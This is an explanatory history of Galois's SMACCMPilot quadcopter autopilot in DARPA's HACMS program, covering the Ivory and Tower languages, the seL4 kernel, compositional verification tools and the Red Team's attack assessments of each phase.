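# SMACCMPilot: Galois and the Verified Quadcopter of DARPA's HACMS Program

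## The problem in 2012: vehicles that were easy to hack

SMACCMPilot is the autopilot software of a research quadcopter. Galois, Inc., a software research company in Portland, Oregon, wrote it for High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a program that the US defense research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. HACMS aimed to produce vehicle software that remote attackers could not exploit. Its method was formal verification, which means proving mathematically, usually with a proof checked by machine, that a program or design has a stated property.

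The literature uses three similar names. SMACCM (Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models) is the HACMS aircraft project, which the avionics company Rockwell Collins led with Galois as a partner. SMACCMPilot is the flight software. SMACCMcopter is the whole quadcopter, including its hardware and a good deal of software that Galois did not write. Even people close to the work mix these up. *Building a High-Assurance Unpiloted Air Vehicle*, a set of Galois slides by Pike, Hickey and colleagues (2013), gives the project's full name under the heading "SMACCMPilot". In *The HACMS program*, Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) describe an attack on the SMACCMPilot in flight when they mean the aircraft. The distinction matters because if attackers fail against the SMACCMcopter, the credit belongs to code from several groups.

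### Buffer overflows and memory safety

A typical car of the time held between 30 and 100 small computers on connected networks. According to Fisher and colleagues, the security researchers Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage showed in 2010 that anyone who reached those networks could replace the software on every computer attached to them, including the ones that control the brakes. In 2011 they did it in four ways without touching the car. One way used a song file that played normally on a PC but contained extra data that triggered a buffer overflow in the car's CD player, which let the attackers run their own code.

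A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program reserves for some data, say 32 bytes for a song title. C and its relative C++ are the most common languages for this kind of software, and C does not check that the title fits. If the file supplies 50 bytes, the last 18 overwrite whatever is next in memory. Sometimes they overwrite the address of the instruction the processor will jump to next, which lets whoever made the file control what the computer does. Reading past the end of a buffer is dangerous too. Heartbleed, a flaw that researchers found in 2014 in the encryption library OpenSSL, came from a missing length check and let attackers read secret keys. Memory safety, the property that a program never reads or writes memory it should not, rules out both mistakes.

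Virus scanners and frequent patches give office computers some protection against such flaws, but they suit vehicles badly. The slides for DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) Proposers’ Day* (2012) list the reasons: small processors, real-time deadlines, extreme pressure on cost, and patches that may need lengthy re-testing or a recall. They also attribute a third of all vulnerabilities to security software itself. Makers of control systems had instead relied on obscurity and on keeping their machines off the network, but that isolation was disappearing. Viruses had already infected the ground-control systems of the Predator and Reaper drones by the program's launch, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA releases formal solicitation for HACMS cyber security initiative for military vetronics* (2012).

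### Why proof looked practical

Testing runs a program on some inputs, while a proof can cover every possible input. Proofs vary widely in what they establish and how much effort they take. Type systems, the automatic checks that a compiler makes on every program, take little effort and scale to programs of any size, but they guarantee only fairly simple properties. Interactive proof assistants take far more effort, since specialists build each proof step by step while the computer checks it, but they can establish full functional correctness, meaning that the program does exactly what its specification requires. In 2017, Fisher and colleagues put the practical limit for these assistants at around 100,000 lines of code.

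They also warn that a proof holds only if its assumptions hold, and that the property it establishes may be weaker than the one the user needs. For example, a memory-safe autopilot can still accept commands from an unauthorized person.

Researchers had promised software without exploitable bugs for decades and had not delivered it. DARPA argued that 2012 was different, partly because solvers for logical formulas had become faster. Many questions about programs reduce to Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the whole formula true. A verification tool can give each relevant bit of memory a variable and write a formula that describes a violation of the desired property. If the solver shows that no assignment satisfies the formula, no violation is possible within the model. No known method is fast on every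 such formula, but good heuristics handle many of those that arise in practice. Daniel Le Berre and colleagues ran the winning solvers of 2002 to 2011 on one machine and one set of problems. The best solver of 2002 needed about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 of the problems, and the best of 2011 needed 40 seconds. Fisher and colleagues call this two orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of 25. Because all the solvers ran on the same hardware, the whole gain came from better software.

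The other reason for confidence was that two groups had already verified practical software. One was seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core that runs with full privileges) from NICTA, an Australian research institute. It has about 10,000 lines of C and a proof of about 480,000 lines. Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, proving it correct took eleven, and work on the proof tools took another nine. The other was CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy at the French institute INRIA, with a proof that its machine code behaves as the source program does. The code and proof together took three person-years. Fisher and two colleagues, all DARPA program managers, write that these projects were crucial to the decision to fund HACMS.

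CompCert had also done well in a hard outside test. John Regehr, a programming-language researcher, tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and in 2011 reported 325 bugs. He also found some in CompCert, but they were in a part of the compiler that the proof did not yet cover and in the proof's model of the hardware. In about six processor-years of testing, he found no case in which the verified middle of the compiler produced wrong code. This is good evidence that proofs remove bugs where they apply, and that the remaining bugs are likely to be in unverified code or in the proof's model of the hardware.

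None of this made it feasible to prove all of an aircraft's software correct. The Boeing helicopter that HACMS later took on carried about 87,000 lines of C++ on one computer and 20,000 lines of C on another. At seL4's rate of roughly one person-year of proof per thousand lines, verifying all of it would have taken more than a hundred person-years. HACMS would have to prove a great deal about a small core of the software and, for the rest, settle for automatic guarantees that took less effort.

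### How DARPA set up the program

Kathleen Fisher, a programming-language researcher from Tufts University who had joined DARPA in 2011, presented HACMS to prospective bidders on February 21, 2012. She wanted tools that would take a specification and generate both the code and a machine-checkable proof that the code met the specification. The program was to run in three 18-month phases.

Each team worked on two vehicles: an open research platform that everybody in the program could examine, and a military vehicle that only people from its own organization could access. The aircraft team used an open-source quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird (ULB), a 32-foot, 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. The researchers developed their tools on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the ULB. This let the researchers work despite the secrecy of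 the military vehicle, and it tested whether engineers who had not invented the tools could use them. A separate team did the same for ground vehicles.

DARPA also hired attackers, the Red Team, to assess every vehicle at the start and again after each phase. Draper Laboratory, an engineering nonprofit, led the team. Assured Information Security, a company that breaks into systems for its clients, did most of the attacking, while Draper and Oxford University built tools for analyzing the defenders' code. In DARPA's plan, an attack succeeded if it ran arbitrary code on the vehicle, made sensors deliver false values or prevented users from achieving their mission.

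The attackers had the source code and the documents, and they sat in on design meetings, according to Fisher in *DARPA’s HACMS Program*. After each assessment they told the defenders what they had found, so that the defenders could fix it in the next version. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues call them "friendly adversaries" in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, the aircraft team's own account. The attackers' access made their attacks well informed, but their feedback also means that the later versions owed some of their strength to ordinary bug-hunting by the same people who would test them again.

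Rockwell Collins announced on September 17, 2012 that it had been selected as prime contractor for aircraft, according to Shephard Media's *Rockwell Collins selected for UAV cyber security programme*. Its project, SMACCM, had five members and a joint budget of US$18 million, according to *SMACCM*, the project page of Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4. The University of Minnesota's funding record, *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models*, gives the project's dates as August 1, 2012 to April 28, 2017.

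Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota built tools for checking the whole system's design: which components it has, what data may pass between them, and whether security properties follow. Galois wrote the autopilot and created two programming languages for it, Ivory and Tower. NICTA, whose group later became part of the Australian research organization Data61, supplied the operating systems. Boeing contributed the ULB, knowledge of what military aircraft need, and the engineers who moved the new technology onto the helicopter.

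Much of the public record comes from these participants and their sponsor, and the two groups sometimes overlap. Pike and colleagues' 2013 slides list John Launchbury, a co-author of the DARPA managers' 2017 overview, among the Galois staff. The Red Team's report is therefore worth reading alongside the others.

### The threat model

The HACMS threat model assumed that attackers had complete knowledge of the system, including the design process, the architecture and all the source code, but no physical access to the vehicle. Fisher and colleagues justify excluding physical attacks on the grounds that a remote attack can strike many vehicles at once over a wide area, while a physical attack of the same reach would cost the attacker far more. The program also assumed that the hardware worked correctly, to keep the task manageable.

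For the aircraft, Cofer and colleagues also assume that an authorized user may give any command, even one that destroys the vehicle, because the designers did not think it their place to limit a military operator in advance. An attacker who takes over an operator's identity can therefore do the same, and the authors concede that they have no straightforward remedy.

The team also assumed that an attacker can always jam the radio link or flood the receiver with messages, so no proof about the software can guarantee that a command will arrive. It therefore set narrower requirements. The aircraft must reject unauthorized commands, carry out authorized ones promptly as long as nobody is blocking the link, and switch to a preset behavior if the link fails.

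*The Fracture Project* (2017), the Red Team's final report from Draper Laboratory, reports that the program also decided early on to exclude many aspects of communications security. The DARPA managers' overview does not mention this exclusion, which is a large one for an aircraft controlled by radio. Under these rules, a failure to break in is good evidence about the security of the vehicle's software, but weaker evidence about the security of communications between the aircraft and its operator.

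### The baseline assessment

Before the defenders changed anything, the Red Team had six weeks of unrestricted access to the vehicles, their documentation and their source code. It demonstrated serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. According to Trustworthy Systems, the news about the research vehicles came at a project meeting in February 2013, and the group welcomed it because it provided a baseline for measuring the new software.

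The attackers took over the quadcopter in flight. They connected to it, sent it a command to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then flew the aircraft themselves. Cofer and colleagues call the quadcopter "trivially compromised" and mention other weaknesses, including that an attacker could overwhelm it with messages.

This was a hobbyist's machine whose software came from ArduPilot, an open-source project with about 25 volunteer developers. Pike and colleagues describe the code as a monolithic program with no security on its communications. Fisher and colleagues suspect that the manufacturer cared more about making sure somebody could always control the aircraft than about keeping strangers out.

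Boeing's engineers had been confident that the ULB was immune to cyberattack, according to *HACMS*, a case study on DARPA's website. The Red Team got into the helicopter's computer system, moved from there to the flight-control computer and gained control of everything. The case study is promotional, but Cofer and colleagues, who include a Boeing engineer, also report that the Red Team compromised the ULB, and say it did so within an hour through configuration and memory problems involving third-party components.

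The two aircraft had different weaknesses. An attacker could take over the quadcopter without exploiting a programming error, because it was designed to accept commands from anyone who used its protocol. Memory safety would not have prevented this. Ordinary authentication would have, without any formal verification, so a before-and-after comparison on the quadcopter overstates its benefit. The ULB is the fairer test of formal verification. Some of its flaws were of the kind that a memory-safe language prevents, but they involved components from outside suppliers, and a manufacturer can seldom rewrite all of those. The team therefore needed a way to keep a compromised component from reaching the flight controls.

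## 2012 to 2014: Galois writes an autopilot in two new languages

Galois had 18 months to deliver a new autopilot, and it began by designing a programming language. In *Building Embedded Systems with Embedded DSLs*, the company's 2014 account, Hickey, Pike and colleagues concede that this sounds "audacious if not ludicrous".

### Why Galois started with a language

Haskell, a functional language with a strict type system, offers the memory safety that C lacks, but its programs were far too big for the aircraft. Pike and colleagues point out in their 2013 slides that a Haskell program that only prints "hello world" takes over a megabyte. The flight computer had 192 kilobytes of working memory. Haskell also gives the programmer little control over how much memory a program uses.

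Galois's answer was Ivory, an embedded domain-specific language, which is a small special-purpose language built as a library inside a general one. ("Embedded" here does not refer to embedded computers.) An Ivory program is a Haskell program that runs on the engineer's desktop, not on the aircraft. Running it builds a data structure that represents the flight code. The Ivory compiler turns that structure into C, and an ordinary C compiler produces the machine code for the aircraft.

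Haskell already had a parser and a type checker, so Galois did not have to write them. The first version of Ivory took about six engineer-months and 6,000 lines of Haskell.

Memory-safe relatives of C already existed, including Cyclone and Mozilla's Rust, but Hickey and colleagues passed them over mainly because they wanted Haskell as a macro language. A macro is code that writes other code before the program runs. C's macros do little more than substitute text, whereas an Ivory programmer can use all of Haskell, with its type checks. *Guilt Free Ivory*, a 2015 paper by Elliott, Pike and colleagues on the language's design, gives the example of a serial port that must run at 115,200 bits per second. Finding the right clock settings can take a complicated search, which an Ivory programmer can do in Haskell on the desktop so that only the resulting numbers end up in the flight code.

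They add that Cyclone no longer had active maintainers and that Rust lacked mature verification tools. Rust also had no stable release until May 2015. Galois's choice was reasonable for 2012, but it meant the company would have to maintain the language itself.

### What Ivory leaves out and what its types track

Ivory gets much of its safety by leaving out features of C that commonly lead programs to access the wrong memory. A pointer in C is a variable that holds a memory address. The programmer can do arithmetic on the address, set it to point at nothing (a null pointer), or discard the type of the data it points to (a void pointer). Ivory allows none of these and instead has references, which always point to an object of a known type.

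Ivory also has no heap, the pool from which C programs request memory as they run. C programmers have to return that memory by hand, and they sometimes forget, or keep using it after returning it. Ivory programs use only global memory, which lasts as long as the program does, and the stack, which holds a procedure's local data and frees it when the procedure ends. Every loop has a constant upper limit on its iterations, except for a special kind of loop for tasks that run forever.

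*Programming Languages for High-Assurance Autonomous Vehicles*, a January 2014 abstract by Pike, Hickey and colleagues, compares these restrictions to the rules for safety-critical C at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Programmers there follow the rules by convention, while Ivory's compiler enforces them. Macros make the restrictions easier to work with. For example, every array in the generated C has a fixed length, but a programmer can write one Haskell function for arrays of any length, and the compiler produces a version for each length the program needs.

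Types do the rest. In C, a type tells the compiler that a value is, say, a 16-bit integer. Ivory's types carry three further kinds of information:

- **Array lengths.** An array of 10 elements and an array of 11 have different types, and so do the indexes into them.
- **Where a reference points.** If a procedure returned a reference to its own stack memory, the caller would hold an address whose contents are gone, known as a dangling pointer. Ivory labels each procedure's local memory with a name that has no meaning outside that procedure. The type of the result cannot include the name, so the compiler rejects the program.
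- **Effects.** The types track whether a piece of code allocates stack memory, contains a return statement, or contains a break, which leaves a loop early. The endless loop of a stabilization task should never end, and an engineer can rule out both return and break there.

Galois expressed Ivory's rules in Haskell's type system rather than writing a separate checker, so mistakes showed up almost immediately. The quick feedback mattered because a full build of the autopilot took over seven minutes, and an engineer who had to load each change onto the board could test only a few per hour. But the error messages described the underlying Haskell machinery and were hard to read.

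### Two examples from the 2014 paper

Hickey and colleagues illustrate array safety with a small procedure, `setBaz`. It takes a reference to a record with two fields, a byte called `bar` and an array of ten 16-bit integers called `baz`, and sets all ten integers to a given value.

A C programmer would write a loop and choose its limits by hand. If the loop runs from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 9, it writes an eleventh integer into whatever follows the array. In Ivory the programmer writes no limits. An operation called `arrayMap` runs a piece of code once for every valid index, and the `!` operator looks up an element. The type of `!` is:

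`Ref s (Array len area) -> Ix len -> Ref s area`

That is, given a reference to an array of length `len` and an index of type `Ix len`, it returns a reference to one element. Both uses of `len` must match, so because `baz` has length 10, the index must have type `Ix 10`, whose only values are 0 to 9. The compiler infers this type from the body of the loop and generates a C loop from 0 to 9. The program needs no run-time check because the index cannot go outside the array.

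The paper's other example tests whether `a - b` is greater than zero when `a` is 10 and `b` is 250. Both are unsigned 8-bit integers, which can hold values from 0 to 255. C first widens both values to its standard integer type and gets −240, so the test is false. Ivory calculates in the size of the operands. Eight bits cannot hold −240, so the result wraps around to −240 + 256 = 16, and the test is true.

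C's answer is mathematically correct here, but Ivory's has the advantage of being the same on every processor. The size of C's standard integer varies, so if `a` and `b` had 16 bits each, the answer in C would be yes on a processor with 16-bit standard integers and no on one with 32-bit integers. Galois distilled the example from a real bug in ArduPilot, the hobbyist autopilot it was replacing. Galois found more hidden assumptions about integer sizes when it moved parts of ArduPilot from an 8-bit processor to a 32-bit one.

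### Tower: from procedures to a whole program

An autopilot has to do many things at once, such as reading sensors, adjusting motors and receiving radio messages. Programmers divide such software into tasks, and a real-time operating system decides which task runs when. This is risky on a small microcontroller, because the operating system has no hardware support for keeping one task out of another's memory.

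Ivory produced safe code within each task, but the "glue code" that started the tasks and passed data between them was still handwritten C, specific to one operating system. Hickey and colleagues write that this glue code "was ruining both our productivity and our assurance story". They built Tower, an extension of Ivory, in about four engineer-months and 3,000 lines of Haskell. The programmer lists the tasks and the channels between them, and Tower generates the glue code.

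Their example program blinks a light. It creates a channel for true-or-false values and gives the sending end to a task called "blink" and the receiving end to a task called "lightswitch". Every 100 milliseconds, "blink" uses the current time to work out whether the light should be on and sends the answer. In the 2013 slides, the light is on when the time in milliseconds, divided by 200, leaves a remainder below 100. When a message arrives, "lightswitch" turns the light on or off. Neither task calls the operating system directly. If "blink" tried to send a number, the program would fail its type check before anyone loaded it onto a board.

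The set of tasks and channels is fixed before the program runs, so engineers can calculate how much memory the system needs and analyze whether every task can meet its deadlines. Fixing them in advance also lets Tower generate code from one description for either FreeRTOS, a common open-source operating system, or eChronos, the verified one from NICTA. From the same description, Tower can draw a diagram of the tasks and write a model in AADL, a standard language for describing system architectures, which the partners' checking tools could analyze.

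### SMACCMPilot in 2014

SMACCMPilot ran on a circuit board from PX4, another open-source autopilot project. The board had a 168 MHz ARM processor, an accelerometer, a gyroscope, a magnetometer and a barometer. The software combined the sensor readings into an estimate of the aircraft's position and orientation, which is called sensor fusion. It then used that estimate to calculate corrections and sent power commands to the motors. Other layers handled navigation and communication with the ground.

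SMACCMPilot encrypted its radio link, which addressed the weakness that had let the Red Team hijack the original quadcopter. Encryption and decryption ran in separate tasks.

The software had 30 tasks, 47 channels and 57 shared variables. Most of the variables were tuning parameters that the operator could change by radio. Galois wrote about 10,000 lines of Ivory for the application and 3,000 for the board, and a program generated another 10,000 to pack and unpack radio messages. This code compiled to about 48,000 lines of C.

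Hickey and colleagues compare SMACCMPilot with the two leading open-source autopilots of the time. ArduPilot had over 60,000 lines of C++. PX4 had about 50,000 lines of C and C++, half of them for hardware support, and depended on an operating system of more than 50,000 lines. SMACCMPilot's operating system had about 4,000. The comparison is only approximate because ArduPilot and PX4 had more high-level autonomous features. The clearest difference is that ArduPilot ran in three "pseudo-threads", while SMACCMPilot had 30 tasks. Many small tasks and explicit channels make it much easier to trace which parts of the software a radio message can reach.

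The two languages took about 14 engineer-months and the autopilot another 22, for a total of about three engineer-years. The paper's abstract lists less than two engineer-years, which is accurate for the autopilot but excludes the languages.

The line count is inflated because Ivory generates repetitive C. In January 2014, Pike and colleagues estimated that a person would have needed about 25,000 lines for the same application. That comes to roughly 1,100 lines per engineer-month for the autopilot alone, or 700 if work on the languages is included. Hickey and colleagues report a "dramatic increase in productivity", but no second team wrote the same autopilot in C for comparison. Their evidence about bugs is more convincing. They no longer spent time on memory crashes or faulty communication between tasks, and most of the remaining bugs came from misunderstanding what the autopilot should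 do.

### What remained unproved, and what changed by 2017

#### The compiler

In 2014 Galois had no proof that the Ivory compiler turned safe Ivory into safe C. Hickey and colleagues acknowledged that this gave less assurance than a fully verified toolchain such as CompCert. They relied on the compiler's small size, which made it easier to inspect and test. When a kind of bug turned up several times, they changed the language or compiler to prevent it.

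By 2015, Elliott and colleagues had a partial proof, which covered a simplified language called Core Ivory that they defined in the proof assistant Isabelle. They proved that a program that passes Core Ivory's type checks either finishes or keeps running, and never tries to use memory that does not exist. The model took less than a person-month to build, and the proof was about 2,500 lines long.

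Core Ivory had no arrays or records, however, so the proof did not cover even `setBaz`. It also had no formal link to the real compiler. The work still helped Galois find bugs. For instance, the real Ivory let a procedure end without returning the value its type required, so the caller could receive an out-of-bounds array index. Galois also found bugs in how Ivory initialized references, which could occur in the implementation but not in the model.

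Elliott and colleagues also describe a possible problem between Ivory and C. Two procedures, one expecting a number and the other a reference, could have the same name in the generated C. A call meant to pass the number 0 to the first may then reach the second, and C accepts the 0 as a null pointer. The resulting program is unsafe, although each piece of Ivory is correctly typed. Galois added a separate check to catch this. The example shows why "guaranteed memory-safe" was too strong a description of code from an unverified compiler, even though the design ruled out most of the usual mistakes.

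Cofer and colleagues, describing the finished aircraft in 2018, mention no proof of the full compiler.

#### The run-time checks

Haskell's type system cannot practically rule out every arithmetic error. In C, dividing by zero and adding signed numbers whose sum is too large for its type are both undefined, so the C standard allows the program to do anything. Ivory's compiler therefore inserts a check before such operations. SMACCMPilot contained about 2,500 checks that the compiler could not resolve at compile time.

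The engineer decides what happens when a check fails. During testing, Galois had the program stop so that someone could examine it. In flight, stopping could be as bad as the original error, but ignoring the failure leaves the behavior undefined. The best solution is to prove that the checks never fail, which Galois hoped to do but had not yet done in 2014.

It had tried with CBMC, a model checker for C that relies on a solver of the kind described earlier. CBMC builds its formula by unrolling loops and expanding procedure calls, so the formula for a whole autopilot is enormous, and the method stopped working as SMACCMPilot grew. There were also many checks that hold only if the hardware delivers sensible values, so an engineer has to define what counts as sensible. Other checks involved non-linear arithmetic, such as multiplying two variables, which the tool could not decide.

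The 2015 version of Ivory had a prototype verification tool that could analyze one procedure at a time, relying on stated assumptions about the others. Galois used it to find an off-by-one error in a buffer and to verify part of the autopilot's safety logic. Neither Elliott and colleagues nor Cofer and colleagues report that anyone proved all the checks. The Red Team later analyzed the Ivory and Tower code itself.

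#### The borrowed C++ library

SMACCMPilot still used a few components from ArduPilot in 2014. The largest was a sensor-fusion library of about 10,000 lines of C++. Ivory's guarantees did not apply to it, and because the microcontroller could not keep tasks out of each other's memory, an error in the library could have corrupted any other task. This was arguably the most serious gap in the 2014 version.

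It was also the one that Galois closed most completely. By the end of HACMS, Ivory code had replaced all the flight-control functions, according to Cofer and colleagues. For sensor fusion, Galois used an extended Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts the aircraft's motion and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The filter needs the derivatives of the equations of motion, and it is easy to make mistakes when deriving and coding them by hand. Galois instead wrote a short description of the model in Haskell and let existing Haskell libraries calculate the derivatives. Those libraries also accept Ivory expressions in place of numbers, so this approach produced C code for the whole filter.

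The final system also relied on a new tool, Trusted Build, to generate the connecting code and the configuration from the AADL model, and most of that tool was unverified too.

#### The flight behavior

Nobody had verified that SMACCMPilot would fly the aircraft correctly. Pike and colleagues listed this among the open problems in 2013. A few months later they wrote that they were far from a formal specification of what an autopilot should do, and that producing one would be a research topic. Without a specification, the code could not be proved correct. Ivory could prevent a navigation error from corrupting memory, but not from sending the aircraft to the wrong place.

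### Use and maintenance since then

Boeing's engineers used Ivory, which was one of the things HACMS had set out to test. Galois gave the language an alternative C-like syntax, and Boeing wrote all its Ivory code in it, including part of a communications standard for unmanned aircraft. By 2015, well over 100,000 lines of Ivory existed.

On March 25, 2014, Lee Pike, who led much of the work at Galois, uploaded Ivory's first public release, Galois' *ivory 0.1.0.0* (2014), to Hackage, the public archive of Haskell packages. As of August 2026, the newest version listed on the package's Hackage page, Galois' *ivory*, was from April 5, 2019. Ivory has gone more than seven years without a release, so a new project should regard it as unmaintained. It still has some use outside Galois, including in ReactHome, a framework for industrial and other control devices.

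SMACCMPilot seems to have ended with the program in 2017. About a year into HACMS, Galois called the autopilot alpha-quality software in *SMACCMPilot* and promised to keep working on it for a few years. The code for the final demonstration is still public, with scripts from Galois that rebuild the software for both onboard computers.

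## 2014 to 2017: the seL4 kernel and the attack tests after each phase

### Phase 1: one computer, attacked by radio

Around the end of 2013, sixteen months into the program, the aircraft team handed its first SMACCMcopter to the Red Team. The aircraft still had only one computer. According to Fisher and colleagues, the team had moved the hobbyist software to a slightly more powerful ARM chip within six months, then started replacing that software piece by piece with Ivory code. A new module detected attempts to flood the aircraft with messages. The new version could stay stable and hold its altitude and heading, but it had only about 80% of the original's ability to follow GPS waypoints.

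The SMACCMcopter was flying with NICTA's eChronos by January 2014, according to Trustworthy Systems, and by February the group had used a model checker to prove some properties of the eChronos code. Cofer and colleagues call both eChronos and seL4 formally verified, but the seL4 proof goes much further because it covers every behavior of the kernel.

The team said it had proved three properties of the whole system: the SMACCMcopter was memory-safe, it discarded every message that was malformed or lacked valid authentication, and its motor controller would eventually act on every valid message that reached the aircraft, though with no guaranteed deadline.

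The claim about memory safety was too strong, because the Ivory compiler had not been proved correct and the software included a borrowed C++ library. The type checks were good evidence that the Ivory code was memory-safe, but they did not prove that all the software on the aircraft was.

The Red Team had six weeks, with all the source code and design documents, to try to disrupt the SMACCMcopter by radio, but it could not break in. An unnamed penetration tester at DARPA said the aircraft was probably "the most secure UAV on the planet". It was clearly more secure than the baseline, though authentication alone may account for much of the improvement.

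Boeing changed much less on the helicopter in this phase. It modeled the design of the mission computer's software and put seL4 underneath the existing, otherwise unchanged Linux system. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick, Kuz and colleagues, 2018) notes that this step adds no security by itself and only makes it possible to split the software up later.

### The tools that joined the parts

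Checking each component alone can't show that an aircraft drops every bad message, because that depends on the path messages take through many components. Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota built two tools, AGREE and Resolute, to check properties like this one. Both work on a model of the system in AADL, the architecture language in which Tower could generate models. The model describes the processors, the tasks, the connections between them and the data they exchange, but not the code inside each component.

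In AGREE (Assume-Guarantee Reasoning Environment), every component has a contract listing what the component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. AGREE then tries to prove that the components' contracts together imply the contract for the whole system.

Cofer, Backes and colleagues (2016), in *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models*, give a small example with three components. The system must keep its output below 50 whenever its input is below 10. Component A assumes an input below 20 and guarantees an output of less than twice its input. B also assumes an input below 20 and guarantees an output of less than its input plus 15. C adds two inputs. Suppose that all values are whole numbers, that A receives the system's input and passes its result to B and C, and that B passes its own result to C. The proof then runs as follows:

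1. The system's input is at most 9, which satisfies A's assumption. A's output is less than 18, so it is at most 17.
2. An input of 17 satisfies B's assumption. B's output is less than 32, so it is at most 31.
3. C's output is at most 17 + 31 = 48, which is below 50.

If the values could be fractions, the output could come close to 55, and AGREE would produce a counterexample instead of a proof. The method scales to large designs because it needs only the contracts, not the code. But model checking or testing must still show that the code of the lowest-level components meets its contracts.

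Boeing's helicopter, the ULB, uses STANAG 4586, a communications standard that gives ground stations different levels of authority. For instance, one station may control only the camera, while another may set waypoints. The team used AGREE to verify that the design grants each station an appropriate level and ignores commands that exceed it.

Resolute handles claims that are harder to express as contracts. It builds an assurance case, an argument in which each claim rests on smaller claims or on evidence. For example, the claim that the aircraft executes only unmodified commands from the ground station rests on two smaller claims, that the encryption is sound and that every command passes through the decryption component before anything acts on it. Resolute can check the second claim in the AADL model, but the first needs other evidence. When an engineer changes the design, Resolute updates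 the argument.

Trusted Build turned the model into a working system by generating the task priorities, the configuration of each operating system and the code that connects components. This removed a common source of error, in which engineers analyze one design and build another. The tool was mostly unverified, however. Cofer and colleagues name one verified part, the code for passing messages between components on seL4. An undetected bug elsewhere in the tool could have produced a system that differed from the model. The successor program, CASE, addressed this gap. *Briefcase Full of Proofs* (Cofer, 2021) lists among CASE's tasks generating code with a proof that it is equivalent to the model.

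### Phase 2: a second computer with an untrusted partition

In Phase 2 the team made the quadcopter more like the helicopter by giving it two computers. The flight computer kept the aircraft stable, while the new mission computer communicated with the ground and directed the route. A CAN bus, the kind of network that cars use, connected them.

The team also added untrusted software to the mission computer. Linux controlled the camera and Wi-Fi hardware and ran a program that recognized objects in the camera's video. The verified parts had to keep working even if an attacker already controlled this software.

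Klein and colleagues describe a design in which a cryptography component sits between the ground-station radio, the Linux system and the connection to the flight computer. It forwards only authenticated commands to the flight computer. Linux can send the component image data for the ground station but has no other route to the flight computer. The design works only if Linux cannot bypass the component, which seL4 was meant to ensure.

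#### How seL4 confines a hostile program

A person with root access to an ordinary Linux computer can read all its memory and replace any of its software. On the SMACCMcopter, Linux was itself a guest in a virtual machine, and only seL4 ran with full control of the processor. Root access therefore gave an attacker control of Linux and nothing else. The confinement works in four steps:

1. **Setup.** When the computer starts, an initial program has access to all available memory. It follows a fixed description of the system to create the components and give each one its permissions. A system of this size has tens of thousands of such objects and permissions, so a tool, CAmkES, generates the description from the list of components and connections.
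2. **Memory.** Each component has its own address space, a map from the addresses it uses to physical memory. If no entry in the map leads to the memory that holds the encryption keys, the component has no address with which to read or overwrite them.
3. **Requests.** To do anything beyond its own memory, such as sending a message or stopping a task, a component must ask the kernel. It has to present a capability, which combines a reference to one object with a set of rights to it. The kernel stores the capabilities itself, so a program cannot forge one.
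4. **Messages.** The hostile Linux system does hold a capability to send messages to the cryptography component. It can send whatever it likes there, but this does not give it access to the other component's memory.

The NICTA group proved that the kernel's C code does what its specification requires, then built on that proof to establish security properties. *Authority confinement* means no component can gain more authority than the system's access policy allows. *Integrity* means a component cannot change data unless the policy allows it. *Confidentiality* means a component cannot learn about another without permission, although the proof does not cover timing channels, in which an attacker infers a secret from how long operations take.

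Galois's work mattered at the last step. The kernel delivers malicious messages as well as harmless ones, so the receiving code has to handle both. The team wrote the communication, cryptography and mission-management code in Ivory, which protects it from memory errors but does not prove that it makes the right decisions. Klein and colleagues assume that the cryptography component behaves correctly. Klein's group deserves most of the credit for keeping Linux in its partition, while Galois deserves most of the credit for the code that receives messages from it.

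#### Whether the proof covered these aircraft

Proofs about a kernel depend on the processor, because the code that manages memory differs between processors. In October 2018, more than a year after HACMS ended, Klein and colleagues reported that the full set of proofs, down to the machine code, held for ARMv7 processors. They claimed only functional correctness for ARMv7 with hypervisor extensions, which provide hardware support for running guest systems such as Linux. They listed x86 among the processors that could run seL4 but reported no proof for it.

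The quadcopter's mission computer had an ARM Cortex-A15, an ARMv7 processor with virtualization extensions. It almost certainly used them, since it ran Linux as a guest. By 2018, there was a proof that the C code of the seL4 version using these extensions met its specification, but no proof that the integrity and confidentiality results also held for that version. The proofs probably covered no more than this during the 2015 tests.

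The assurance for the helicopter was weaker. Its original mission computer had an x86 processor, and Cofer and colleagues mention no replacement. If Boeing kept it, the kernel on the ULB had no proof for its processor. Much of seL4 is the same on every processor, so the ARM proof is still a reason for confidence, but the memory management that isolation depends on differs. Cofer and colleagues describe the kernel on both aircraft as proved down to the binary and do not mention these distinctions.

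The proofs also had gaps above the kernel. The proof about the initial program covered a precise model of it, not its actual code. CAmkES could generate proofs for only one of its three kinds of connection between components. The argument that these results made the whole aircraft secure remained informal.

#### The test with root access

The Red Team again had six weeks and all the source code. It first tried to break into the vehicles remotely and failed. It was also given root access to the Linux partition, so it could run any code there. According to Fisher and colleagues, it could not get out of the partition or disrupt the operation of either aircraft.

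The attackers then launched an attack from inside the Linux partition while the quadcopter was flying. They destroyed the vision application, but all the functions needed for flight kept working. This was a much harder test than the one in Phase 1 because the attackers did not have to spend time looking for a way in, and better authentication could not explain their failure to escape the partition. The result is the best experimental evidence from HACMS for isolation as a defense, although six weeks without an escape does not prove that escape is impossible.

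The ULB helicopter reached its main milestone of this phase on July 24, 2015, 18 months earlier than planned, when it flew at Mesa, Arizona, with seL4 on its mission computer. The safety pilot noticed no difference in its handling. By then, Boeing had rewritten part of the mission software in Ivory and added components to authenticate ground stations and check their level of authority.

### Phase 3: geofencing and the 2017 demonstrations

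In the last phase, both aircraft gained geofencing, software that overrides other commands to keep an aircraft inside a set area if an attack or an ordinary bug would take it outside. The ULB also received software that determines whether it is on the ground. Fisher and colleagues write that the team proved both of the ULB's new functions correct, but Draper Laboratory later reported a geofence violation on one of the aircraft, which it attributed to a weak specification.

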